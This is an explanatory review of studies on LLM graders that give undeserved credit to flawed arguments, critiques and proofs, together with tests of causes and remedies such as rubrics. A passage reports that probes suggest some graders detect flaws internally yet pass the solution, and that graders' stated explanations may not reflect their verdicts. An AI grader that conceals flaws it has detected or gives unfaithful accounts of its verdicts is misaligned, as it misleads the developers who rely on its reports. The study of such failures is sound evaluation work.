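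The expert gave these critiques at most 0.1, so the undeserved credit averaged at least 0.62 for the model-written ones and 0.52 for the others. Critiques selected for very low expert ratings will include some that the expert judged too harshly, but this explains little of the undeserved credit, because experts' ratings of the same critique rarely differ by close to 0.5.

It is less certain that Qwen favours critiques by language models. Cooper and colleagues chose many of the model-written critiques because they had divided or impressed LLM graders, so the bad ones among them are more likely than usual to mislead such a grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen in particular, but the selection could still explain some or all of the difference. The shares of 29% and 10% also represent only 17 and 4 critiques,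 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points.

The human-written critiques did not go through that selection, so their mean of 0.62 is better evidence of a general problem. Qwen gave more than half marks to critiques that, in the expert's view, posed almost no problem for the position. These figures cover only Qwen, which is a fairly small model. Opus 4.8's ranking error is about half of Qwen's, but ranking error doesn't show whether it also gives worthless critiques high scores.

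### Counterexamples to definitions

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample. For example, someone might define a game as an activity done for fun, but poker is still a game when a professional plays it without enjoying it. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this for 20 concepts. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process started again.

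Drucker (a philosopher), Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the five judges accepted 32% as valid, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same set. The counts below come from the published figures and cover 300 pairs, each made up of a human verdict and the model's verdict on the same item.

| | Opus 4.5 accepted | Opus 4.5 rejected |
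|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

In 96 of the 108 disagreements, the model accepted a counterexample that people rejected. It accepted 88% of the counterexamples that people accepted, but also 47% of those they rejected.

The people didn't agree well with one another either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of people, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus 4.5 and each person. Someone could therefore argue that the model is a sixth rater with its own standard rather than a lenient grader.

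The acceptance rates count against this. Judging by the agreement figures, each person accepted roughly 20% to 40% of the counterexamples, well below the model's 60%. The model's standard also can't be very different in kind from theirs. If its verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, there would have been about 38 cases in which only the person accepted the counterexample (300 × 0.32 × 0.40), but there were only 12. Opus 4.5 mostly seems to look for the same merits as the human raters but to apply a lower standard.

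A few items do suggest a different standard. One counterexample was a children's game of make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 said it is, and cited developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. How people use a word is good evidence about what it means, so this reason carries some weight. But specialists may use "game" as a technical term, and an appeal to them can sound more decisive than it is.

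The model was also grading counterexamples it had written itself. If one copy of a model accepted a counterexample when writing it, another copy is likely to accept it too, and models grade their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. The gap might have been smaller if people had written the counterexamples.

To test whether the model is merely lenient or applies a different standard from people, a tester could ask it for a score instead of a verdict, then raise the pass mark until it accepts as many counterexamples as people do. Two human raters disagreed on about a third of the items. If the model disagreed with people no more often than that after the adjustment, its main fault was a low pass mark, which is easy to correct. If it disagreed more often, a stricter pass mark would not be enough.

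Opus 4.5 did not simply reward elaborate text. When three other models played the game for 50 rounds, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus 4.5's ratings for accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5.

### Legal answers

German exam law separates the quality of an argument from its conclusion. Examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently with weighty reasons, although a weak argument for a defensible solution can still lose marks. According to Nagl's survey of legal grading, nobody has tested whether automatic graders of legal answers follow this rule. Results from BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, give some reason to doubt that they do. An LLM grader with a reference solution disagreed with human graders most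 about presentation and about results that candidates had reached by a different route.

Legal experts also disagree a good deal. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. If r is the reliability of one grader, the average of k graders has a reliability of

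k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With r = 0.58, this gives 0.81 for three graders and 0.96 for 17, so even two extra experts make the standard much more dependable.

The reliability of human graders matters when a study claims that an LLM grader is as good as a person. BenGER's grader correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders, whose individual reliability was 0.63. These figures are not directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than one person's grades. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such graders has a reliability of 0.84, so a fourth person of similar skill should correlate with it at about √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73. On this measure, the model does about as well as another human grader would.

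Models grade worse when they have less reference material. Without a sample solution or marking scheme, GPT-5's agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 on 71 criminal-law scripts and 0.58 on 16 public-law scripts. Human graders' agreement with each other on the public-law scripts was 0.91.

More information doesn't always prevent undeserved credit, though. The grader that gave high marks to three failed judgments in the Polish exam had both the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

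LLM graders can also make a contested question look settled. In a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners disagreed about how to grade answers in cases the grading regulation did not cover. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 gave scores in or near the range that most examiners favoured, and none reproduced the minority's reading, though it was defensible. Adding more LLM graders would not have revealed the disagreement, so a developer who wants to know which questions are contested has to ask several experts.

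### Everyday arguments

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve models with publicly available weights on 1,271 short arguments from public debates on 20 topics. Crowd workers had already compared the arguments in 13,952 pairs, choosing the better one in each pair by its logic, its power to persuade or its help in resolving a disagreement. The models then judged the same pairs by the same criteria.

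Ocampo and colleagues turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γᵢ. The probability that argument i beats argument j is

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with three times the strength of another should win 75% of their comparisons. Fitting the strengths to all the judges' choices produces a ranking, even if no judge has compared every argument with every other.

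The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the workers' choices at a kappa of 0.493. Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the type of correlation. Repeating the test changed at most 7.75% of any model's choices, so more runs would not remove most of the disagreement with people.

It is hard to say how good 0.493 is, because only one worker judged each pair. The low agreement among the judges of counterexamples suggests that a second worker might have agreed with the first no better than the model did. The models are also older and weaker than the current leaders. But even a newer model that matched the workers perfectly might not judge reasons well. Workers can find a bad argument convincing, and if the model chose the same argument, Ocampo and colleagues' test would count that choice as correct.

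## Finding out why a grader gives undeserved credit

Suppose a grader gives full marks to the rationale "91 is not prime, because it is divisible by 3". At least five things could have gone wrong:

- The grader responds to the form of the sentence, which looks like a proof.
- The grader can't tell whether 3 divides 91.
- The grader knows that 91 isn't prime, sees the same conclusion and hardly looks at the reason.
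- The grader assumes that the author meant 7.
- The instructions ask only whether the answer gives a reason.

The score is the same in all five cases, but the remedies differ. A calculator would help a grader that can't divide, but not one that wasn't told to check. To find the cause, a tester changes one thing at a time, such as the wording, the final answer or the instructions, and sees whether the score changes. Several causes can affect the same grader.

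### Fluency and form

Good reasons are often well written, so a grader can be fairly accurate by scoring the prose. Changing the style of a reason while keeping its content can test for this. If the score changes with the style, style is at least part of why the grader gives undeserved credit.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a test of this kind on Qwen 3.6-27B, the model that gave high scores to worthless critiques. The team reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. Qwen rated the reworded critiques almost the same as the originals, both before and after training on expert ratings, and the trained version kept its advantage over the untrained one. Results on the translations were less consistent. On two of the five data splits used for training and testing, the trained version ranked translated critiques worse than the untrained version did. This may be because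 training stopped too early. On the one split where the team trained for longer, the ranking error on translations fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055 after.

Exact wording therefore can't explain Qwen's high scores for bad critiques. Form still could, because a reworded or translated critique may keep its confident tone, technical terms and orderly structure. The team acknowledges that superficial cues could survive rewording. A stricter test would change those cues by putting the bad critique in plain, hesitant language and the good one in polished prose.

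Style affects some scores. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, had two models grade answers in styles that included informal language and non-native phrasing. Essay scores fell sharply, while mathematics and programming scores changed much less. The study attributes this difference to a model's ability to recognise correct algebra however a student words it. But both models gave nearly perfect scores to most mathematics answers, and those scores had almost no correlation with human scores. A grader that gives nearly everyone full marks has little room to show a preference for style, so the mathematics result is only weak evidence that style doesn't affect mathematics grading.

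A rubric can lead human raters to reward form. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored 24 essays by language models and six by Korean students on 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and spelling and suitable register (the level of formality) accounted for 8.19 of those points. The readers did nothing wrong, since the rubric offered those points, but anyone who took the total as a measure of reasoning would be giving credit for spelling and register. Only the scores on the separate criteria show this.

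### Premises the grader cannot check

A grader that can't tell whether a premise is true can judge only how plausible it sounds. One way to test for this is to ask the grader about the premise without showing it the rationale, then supply the correct fact and have it score the rationale again. If the grader is wrong about the premise at first and lowers the score once it has the fact, lack of knowledge was the problem. If it identifies the premise as false when first asked, the undeserved credit has another cause.

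*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-14B graded the answer that Steve Carell voiced Jack Kahuna Laguna, a character in the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants. It accepted the answer as "a well-documented fact". After a web search, it correctly named Johnny Depp and rejected the answer. Searching did not fix every mistake. Some searches missed the relevant evidence, and in other cases the grader had the evidence but still gave the wrong verdict, which lack of knowledge can't explain.

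*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether graders notice problems such as a text relying on an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. When given the relevant line from a correct record, Gemma caught 47 of 48 faults, and GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude caught all 48. GPT-5.5 also wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that were still in force when it had no record, but to none when it had one. A simple lookup in the same record would have caught the faults too, so the result shows only that these graders use a fact when they have it.

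Some premises have to match the question, and a grader might not check that they do. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models, which are trained to give a solution a numerical score for quality. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did.

They also tested how much seeing the question helps reward models choose between solutions. One language model, given a single attempt at each problem, averaged 64.4% accuracy across four sets of mathematics problems. When a reward model picked the best of 16 attempts, accuracy rose to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. The question mattered more for a weaker solver and a different reward model. Picking the best of eight attempts raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question, but only to 32.2% without it. Pairing the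 solutions with the wrong questions reduced accuracy to 24.0%, eliminating the benefit.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. Removing the question from a grader's input can't establish this alone, because solutions often repeat the facts of the problem, so a grader could work out the question from them. The reward models also responded strongly when the team changed the numbers in the question, so they use the question when they have it. But a solution can misstate the problem and still be coherent, and giving the same high score without the question is no evidence that a grader would detect the error. The four reward models tested were small and date from early 2025 or before.

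### Matching the answer and skimming the reasons

A language model that can solve a problem may solve it first, then grade the reasoning leniently if the answers match. This shortcut works when bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, but it fails on matched versions, which all reach the right answer.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as graders on 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers. The team made these from sound solutions to mathematics problems by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or having a model write a circular argument instead. The graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, and full marks for a flawed solution counted as a mistake.

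All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to no more than 2.6% of solutions with both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. When the answer was right, they made many more mistakes:

| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers that got full marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
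| o1 | 74.8% |

The difference might have come from style, because a language model wrote the solutions with wrong answers. The team therefore made 240 new wrong-answer solutions in the style of the original solutions. The five models they tested still caught 89% to almost 100% of them.

People showed a much smaller gap. A group of 195 adults solved 80.8% of the problems they attempted and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. They worked only on the easier, school-level problems, so their results cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

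To find out whether the right answer causes the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models, whose internal workings they could inspect, had graded as correct. They added 1 to each final answer without changing the reasoning. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed from correct to incorrect, depending on the model. In a second test, they kept the original text but replaced the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity that a wrong answer produces. This changed 52.2% to 85.6% of the verdicts.

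The answer clearly affects the verdict, but this doesn't prove that a right answer makes the grader read the reasons less carefully. A grader that had missed the flaw would also reject the solution once its answer was changed to a wrong one. This happens in one of the team's examples, where the solution is a circular argument for an algebraic result. After the change, the grader rejects it only because a coefficient is wrong and never mentions the circularity.

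A tester can separate the two explanations by counting only rejections that identify the planted flaw. The tester can also delete the final answer, so that the grader can't base its verdict on whether the answer is right. If the grader then catches more of the flaws, the answer was interfering with its check of the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had detected flaws they didn't report. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the reasoning was valid. For GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the results depended on the flaw:

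| Flaw | Model rejected the solution | Probe detected the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

The probe detects out-of-order steps better than the model does, so the model seems to represent this fault but pass the solution anyway. When a premise is missing from the question, the probe does no better than the model. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect the gap, which makes it more like the problem of unchecked premises. The probe results are tentative evidence, because a probe could learn to recognise jumbled sentences even if the model doesn't represent them as a fault.

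### Filling gaps for the author

A grader can reasonably fill in an obvious step, but sometimes it fills in one that the author needed to give and then credits the author for it. Models that are good at solving problems may be especially prone to this because they can fill in the step easily.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. In the solution, 40 miles remain after the first stop, "so" Henry travelled 25 miles between the two, with no mention of the 15 miles. DeepSeek R1 identified this omission but wrote that the student must have "internally used" the figure, and gave full marks.

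Their example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less clear. In the problem, someone has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student answers that there are 20 trucks. The solution is full of invented jargon such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but the student also writes that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. Astra rewrote this as t + 2t = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote that equation. But the student stated the condition in words, and any reader can check that 20 + 40 = 60. The solution therefore gives a reason to accept the answer, although it doesn't show how to find it.

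One way to test for gap filling is to ask the grader to quote where the author states each step. If it can't quote a step, the grader probably supplied that step itself. Another way is to vary the size of the gap. Removing the most important step should lower the score a lot, while removing a trivial one should hardly change it, so a grader that gives both versions the same score is being too generous.

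This distinction matters for interpreting the results on missing steps. All nine models had difficulty with them, and people did only about as well as chance. The instructions listed "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of the six worked examples showed one. Some graders may have thought that a solution doesn't need to write out 40 − 15 = 25. The failures therefore combine excessive charity with disagreement about what a solution has to state. ProofGrader's tendency to treat a false claim as an omission is a clearer case of excessive charity.

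Training may encourage gap filling too. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers often create the training labels automatically. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step gets a high label if many of those attempts reach the right answer. A strong model can often reach the right answer despite a gap in the reasoning, so steps can get high labels even when the solution has a gap. Sun and colleagues suspect that this is why one such grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 91% of circular arguments but only 49% of missing steps, though they did not test this by training a grader with different labels.

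### Instructions that ask only whether a reason is present

Sometimes a grader gives undeserved credit by following its instructions exactly. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) includes a checklist that gives one mark for each of four treatments an answer mentions. A candidate who named all four and gave an absurd reason for each would earn full marks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), an LLM grader received a list of valid arguments and reported which ones appeared in each essay. Such schemes can measure which points a writer thought of, but not how well the writer supported them.

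An expert can test a grader's instructions by following them literally. If the expert has to give the same undeserved score, the instructions are at fault. Another test is to tell the grader to reject any reason that is false, irrelevant or insufficient, and see whether its scores become more accurate.

Better instructions do not always prevent undeserved credit. Sun and colleagues told their four open-weight models to fail any solution with a gap, an invalid step or an invented premise, even if the answer was right. All four still did much worse at grading flawed solutions with right answers. The larger group of models had seen an example in which a solution with shuffled steps earned only 1 out of 3, but GPT-5.4 still gave another shuffled solution full marks while calling its order "not ideal".

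Graded examples can also leave a grader to guess the standard. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write out the rubrics they were using to score students' written science answers, then compared these with human rubrics. The two differed considerably, and the models often took shortcuts that bypassed the reasoning human graders expected. Shortcuts were especially common when the models saw graded answers without explanations of the grades, according to the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). If every high-scoring example contains the word "energy", a grader may look for that word instead of the idea.

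The models' accuracy was 33.5% without human rubrics and just over 50% with them. Unclear criteria were therefore part of the problem, but close to half of the scores were still wrong with the rubrics.

### Why the grader's own explanation is weak evidence

It would be easier to ask the grader why it gave a score. The rubrics that Wu and colleagues collected are answers of this kind, but they may not describe what the models did. Each word a language model writes can depend only on what comes before it, so if the model writes the verdict first, the explanation that follows can't have produced the verdict.

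In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models a basic prompt that asked them to compare two summaries of a document, give a verdict and then explain it. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was much better than the other. The team labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, and then varied the labels.

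Even when misleading labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanation changed considerably, by an average of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical explanations) to 1. These figures seem too high, because the team's formula gives 0.5 for unrelated texts, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be more alike than unrelated texts. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

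The team also gave the models summaries with swapped labels, then revealed the true labels. The models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. With the basic prompt, they almost never declared a tie, so they had to pick a winner even when the summaries were nearly equal, and a label could easily change which one they picked. When they had to record evidence with quotations before scoring, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. These results are for summaries, and larger models grading arguments might behave differently.

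Putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad is/ought critique a high score that contradicted a fact in its own explanation. A correct score doesn't mean the explanation is reliable, since *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that models gave varying reasons even when their scores matched human scores. Explanations are also hard to classify. Sun and colleagues used a language model to sort graders' written reasoning by how it handled the flaw, and the model's labels agreed with human labels on only 75 of 100 examples.

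A grader's explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. DeepSeek R1 credited Henry's solution with a subtraction that isn't there, which is a good reason to run the test for gap filling. The table lists the results that point to each cause, with a remedy to try.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| The score changes with the style when the reason stays the same | Response to fluency and form | Put all rationales in one plain style, and score writing separately |
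| The grader is wrong about the premise on its own, and lowers the score once it has the fact | Inability to check the premise | Supply a reference or a search tool |
| The score stays high when the question is missing | Failure to compare the premises with the question | Have the grader match each premise to the question |
| The grader catches more flaws when the final answer is hidden | Lenient reading after the answers match | Hide the answer and check each step |
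| The grader credits a step that it can't quote | Filling gaps for the author | Require a quotation for every step that earns credit |
| An expert who follows the instructions literally gives the same mark | Instructions that ask only for a reason | Write criteria for truth, relevance and sufficiency |

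## Giving the grader a reference solution or a rubric

A reference solution can give a grader the information it needs to tell whether a premise is true. A rubric can supply a proper standard when the grader's instructions ask only for a reason. In tests on mathematical proofs, both aids reduced undeserved credit, the rubric by much more. But a badly worded rubric can also lead a grader to give undeserved credit.

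### How each aid works

Suppose the question is whether a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up below where it started, and why.

A reference solution shows one valid way to reach the answer. Here the solution might be that the rise is 20% of the original price while the cut is 20% of the raised price, so the cut is larger than the rise. A grader can compare an answer with this solution, but it doesn't show how much credit each step should get or which other methods would work.

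A marking scheme assigns points to steps, for example 2 for the right answer, 5 for showing that the cut takes off more than the rise added, and 3 for drawing the conclusion. It can also include deductions, caps on the total and a list of things that earn no points. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such schemes from official solutions to contest problems, with at least 4 of the 7 points for the main ideas and at most 3 for routine work.

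A marking scheme is one kind of rubric. A general rubric applies the same criteria, such as "every premise is true", to every question and leaves the grader to work out what they mean in each case. A rubric for a single question can list the premises and steps that matter.

### How much undeserved credit the aids remove

Ma and colleagues had six graders mark the same proofs with neither aid, with one and with both. The table shows each grader's score inflation in points out of 7.

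| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

A reference solution alone lowered average marks by 0.13 to 0.73 points, and a marking scheme alone lowered them by 1.21 to 2.16. With both, every grader gave higher marks than with the scheme alone, perhaps because graders use the full solution to fill gaps in the proof, though these figures can't confirm this. Only o3 became more accurate when the reference was added to the scheme, so a developer with a weaker grader should try the scheme alone first.

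The breakdown by proof quality suggests that the aids improved o3's grading, although an average error near zero could also come from high marks for bad proofs offset by low marks for good ones. Without the aids, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. With the aids, it gave proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points about 0.8 points more than before. The aids widened the gap between the marks for good and bad proofs, which greater strictness alone would not do.

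The results on proofs by two small models show overly generous grading even more directly, because most of those proofs deserved no marks and any error in grading a worthless proof must be a mark that is too high. With both aids, o3's average error on these models' proofs fell from 1.76 points to 0.49, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 3.65 to 0.75. GPT-4o's fell only from 3.93 to 2.46, so the aids aren't enough when the grader is too weak to use them.

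A reference solution or rubric helps most when the grader couldn't have solved the problem itself. Without either, o3 over-marked other proofs by an average of 1.4 points on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or less.

Mahdavi and colleagues built a reference and a rubric into a workflow for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a separate model call for each step:

1. Group the reference solutions, which came from an online forum, by similarity.
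2. Find the group closest to the proof.
3. Break that solution into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among them.
5. Look for errors in the proof and mark it by the resulting rubric.

One version gives more points for ideas that are harder to think of. Another gives points for milestones, which are intermediate results that a proof might reach by more than one route. The table shows the average error in points and, in brackets, the share of marks within one point of the human mark.

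| Set-up | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no reference | 2.32 (32%) | 1.76 (50%) |
| Closest reference, no rubric | 2.27 (29%) | 1.58 (51%) |
| Reference and basic rubric | 1.49 (63%) | 1.26 (66%) |
| Reference and rubric weighted by difficulty | 1.33 (67%) | 1.19 (69%) |
| Reference and milestone rubric | 1.26 (63%) | 1.20 (68%) |

Again, most of the gain came from the rubric. Averaging the single-pass grader's marks over several runs didn't consistently help, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

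Average error measures agreement and counts marks that are too high and too low equally, but Mahdavi and colleagues also looked at which marks changed. The single-pass grader almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that had made no progress. With a rubric, the marks for such proofs fell enough that a cut-off could separate them fairly well from the rest. Every set-up could already recognise complete proofs, so the improvement came mainly from weak and partial proofs, which are the ones that can receive undeserved credit.

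### Gains in agreement and consistency

Agreement can also rise because the grader and the experts use the same rubric. To test for this, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solutions with new marking schemes that the experts hadn't seen. Its average error was 1.33 points with the reference alone and 0.96 with the original schemes. With new schemes it was 1.16 (written by Gemini) and 1.20 (written by o3), so they achieved less than half of the original schemes' improvement. But they cut score inflation by more than half, from 0.48 with the reference alone to 0.22 (Gemini) and 0.02 (o3). Apparently a grader can become less generous without the experts' exact scheme, but needs it to match their marks closely.

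In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro grade with two rubrics for each problem, while the human experts used only one of them. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems, and the course rubric penalises advanced theorems that the proof doesn't derive. The grader's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, with average errors of 0.13 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues call this rubric insensitivity and conclude that more detailed instructions bring diminishing returns.

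The comparison supports little of that conclusion. If the grader had enforced the course rubric strictly, its scores should have moved away from those of experts using the other one. The two rubrics also overlap heavily. For a problem about paths through a graph, both require the same induction and the same counting argument, so a proof that uses only ordinary tools should score about the same under either. And because the grader always had a rubric, the result measures agreement under two similar standards, not what happens without a rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the failing proofs even when it had the experts' own rubric, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on rubrics.

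*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of setting up an LLM grader on persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The simplest design, a single rubric, cut normalised average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler designs, and having software rewrite the prompt often added noise.

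This doesn't contradict the results on proofs, because a marking scheme adds knowledge about the problem, whereas splitting up a rubric only rearranges what is already there. But the figure of 9 to 25 points measures agreement with expert scores, and only the essays are mainly about the quality of an argument. Dev and colleagues also caution that four sets of tasks are too few to show that the result generalizes. Nagl reaches a similar position on legal exams, where a rubric written for the task does the most to align LLM graders with human ones, but agreement doesn't establish that the scores are valid.

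Consistency is weaker evidence still. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, without human labels. They counted how often a model's choice failed to reverse when the answers swapped places, and how many choices would have to change to give a coherent ranking. Even the best models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the models changing their standard from pair to pair. A grader might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity, which leaves no best answer.

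Having the model fix its standard in advance by writing a rubric for the question reduced the first kind of inconsistency by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. A 16.1% reduction would lower a rate of 25% to about 21%. But a consistent grader can still be fooled, since one that always preferred the more fluent answer would be perfectly consistent. Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 models, the more consistent ones tended to do better on a test with superficially appealing wrong answers. Stronger models may simply be better at both tasks, though, so this doesn't show that a rubric makes any one model harder to fool.

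### How wording decides what earns credit

A rubric rewards whatever its criteria describe, which may differ from what its author had in mind. Here are two answers to the question about the price:

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Plausible but unjustified | Yes. The cut comes after the rise, and a later change counts for more than an earlier one. So the cut takes off more than the rise added, and the price ends up lower. |
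| Justified | Yes. The rise is 20% of the original price, but the cut is 20% of the raised price. So the cut takes off more than the rise added, and the price ends up lower. |

The first answer wrongly assumes that later changes count for more. A 20% cut followed by a 20% rise leaves the price 4% lower, just as the original order does, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. If later changes counted for more, the price would end up higher than it started.

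The points below are invented. Under a loosely worded rubric, a grader that follows the instructions has to give both answers full marks.

| Loose criterion | Points available | Unjustified | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a reason why the cut takes off more than the rise added | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses this to reach the answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

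The stricter version changes the second criterion and adds a deduction and a cap.

| Strict criterion | Points available | Unjustified | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Derives that the cut takes off more than the rise added from a premise that is true and stated | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses this to reach the answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deduction for each false premise | −1 | −1 | 0 |
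| Total before the cap | | 4 | 10 |
| Total after a cap of 2 if the second criterion fails | | 2 | 10 |

The difference between the two answers grows from 0 to 8 points. The new criterion accounts for 5 of them, the deduction for 1 and the cap for 2. In that criterion, "true" rules out the false premise, "stated" stops the grader from supplying a premise itself, and "derives" rules out a true remark that doesn't support the step, such as "shops often raise prices before a sale". If the score is for reasoning alone, the 2 points for the right answer should also be removed.

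A cap also forces the grader to act on the faults it finds. Gonzalez and colleagues report that when graders could write an analysis, they often identified a substantial flaw and still passed the proof. It is safer to have the model judge each criterion and let a program add the points and apply the cap, so that the model's general impression can't override the sum. The model can also quote a passage for each verdict, but as Nagl notes, a quotation only locates the passage, and someone still has to check that it meets the criterion.

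A grader that treats later changes as counting for more will give the first answer 10 points under either rubric, because better wording doesn't give the grader knowledge it lacks. The rubric can address this by listing "the later change counts for more" among the reasons that earn no points, and by including the check of reversing the order of the changes.

### Valid answers that take another route

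A third answer might be "Yes, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96." This is a complete justification that works for any starting price. But it never compares the cut with the rise, so a literal grader would give it no points for the second and third criteria. It would get 2 points, the same as the answer with the false premise.

The strict rubric is faulty because it requires the middle step of one particular route. Its author could replace the second and third criteria with a single criterion worth 8 points, "derives from true and stated premises that the final price is below the original". Alternatively, the author could list the routes separately, each with its own points, and count only the highest-scoring one. Ma and colleagues' instructions for writing schemes require this, because a grader that added points across routes could reward two half-finished arguments as if they were a complete argument.

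How literally the grader should follow the scheme depends on the grader. Ma and colleagues compared telling graders to accept equivalent steps with telling them to penalise any deviation from the scheme. The literal instruction made o3 too harsh, moving its inflation from about zero to −0.30 and its average error from 0.96 to 1.10. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate, reducing its inflation from 0.63 to 0.32 and its average error from 1.34 to 1.23. But o3, Gemini and o4-mini all became slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem, so the instruction lowered their marks without making them better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

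Giving the grader several reference solutions also helps, because it can use the one closest to the answer, as in Mahdavi and colleagues' workflow. No list will cover every valid approach. Nagl proposes that a grader of legal exams should flag any approach the rubric doesn't cover and leave it to the examiner.

### Credit that adds up for an argument that fails

A failed argument can still get a high score through partial credit. One of Ma and colleagues' grading schemes is for a 2025 USAMO problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. If the last proof is flawed, the scheme caps the total at 5 out of 7, which is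 what the first three steps are worth, so a solution can still get full credit for those steps.

A mark of 5 out of 7 may be fair in a contest, where partial marks reward progress. But the argument doesn't establish its conclusion without the last fact, so a reader who takes the mark to mean "mostly justified" will be misled. A developer who needs both kinds of information should record one result for progress and another for whether every necessary step holds.

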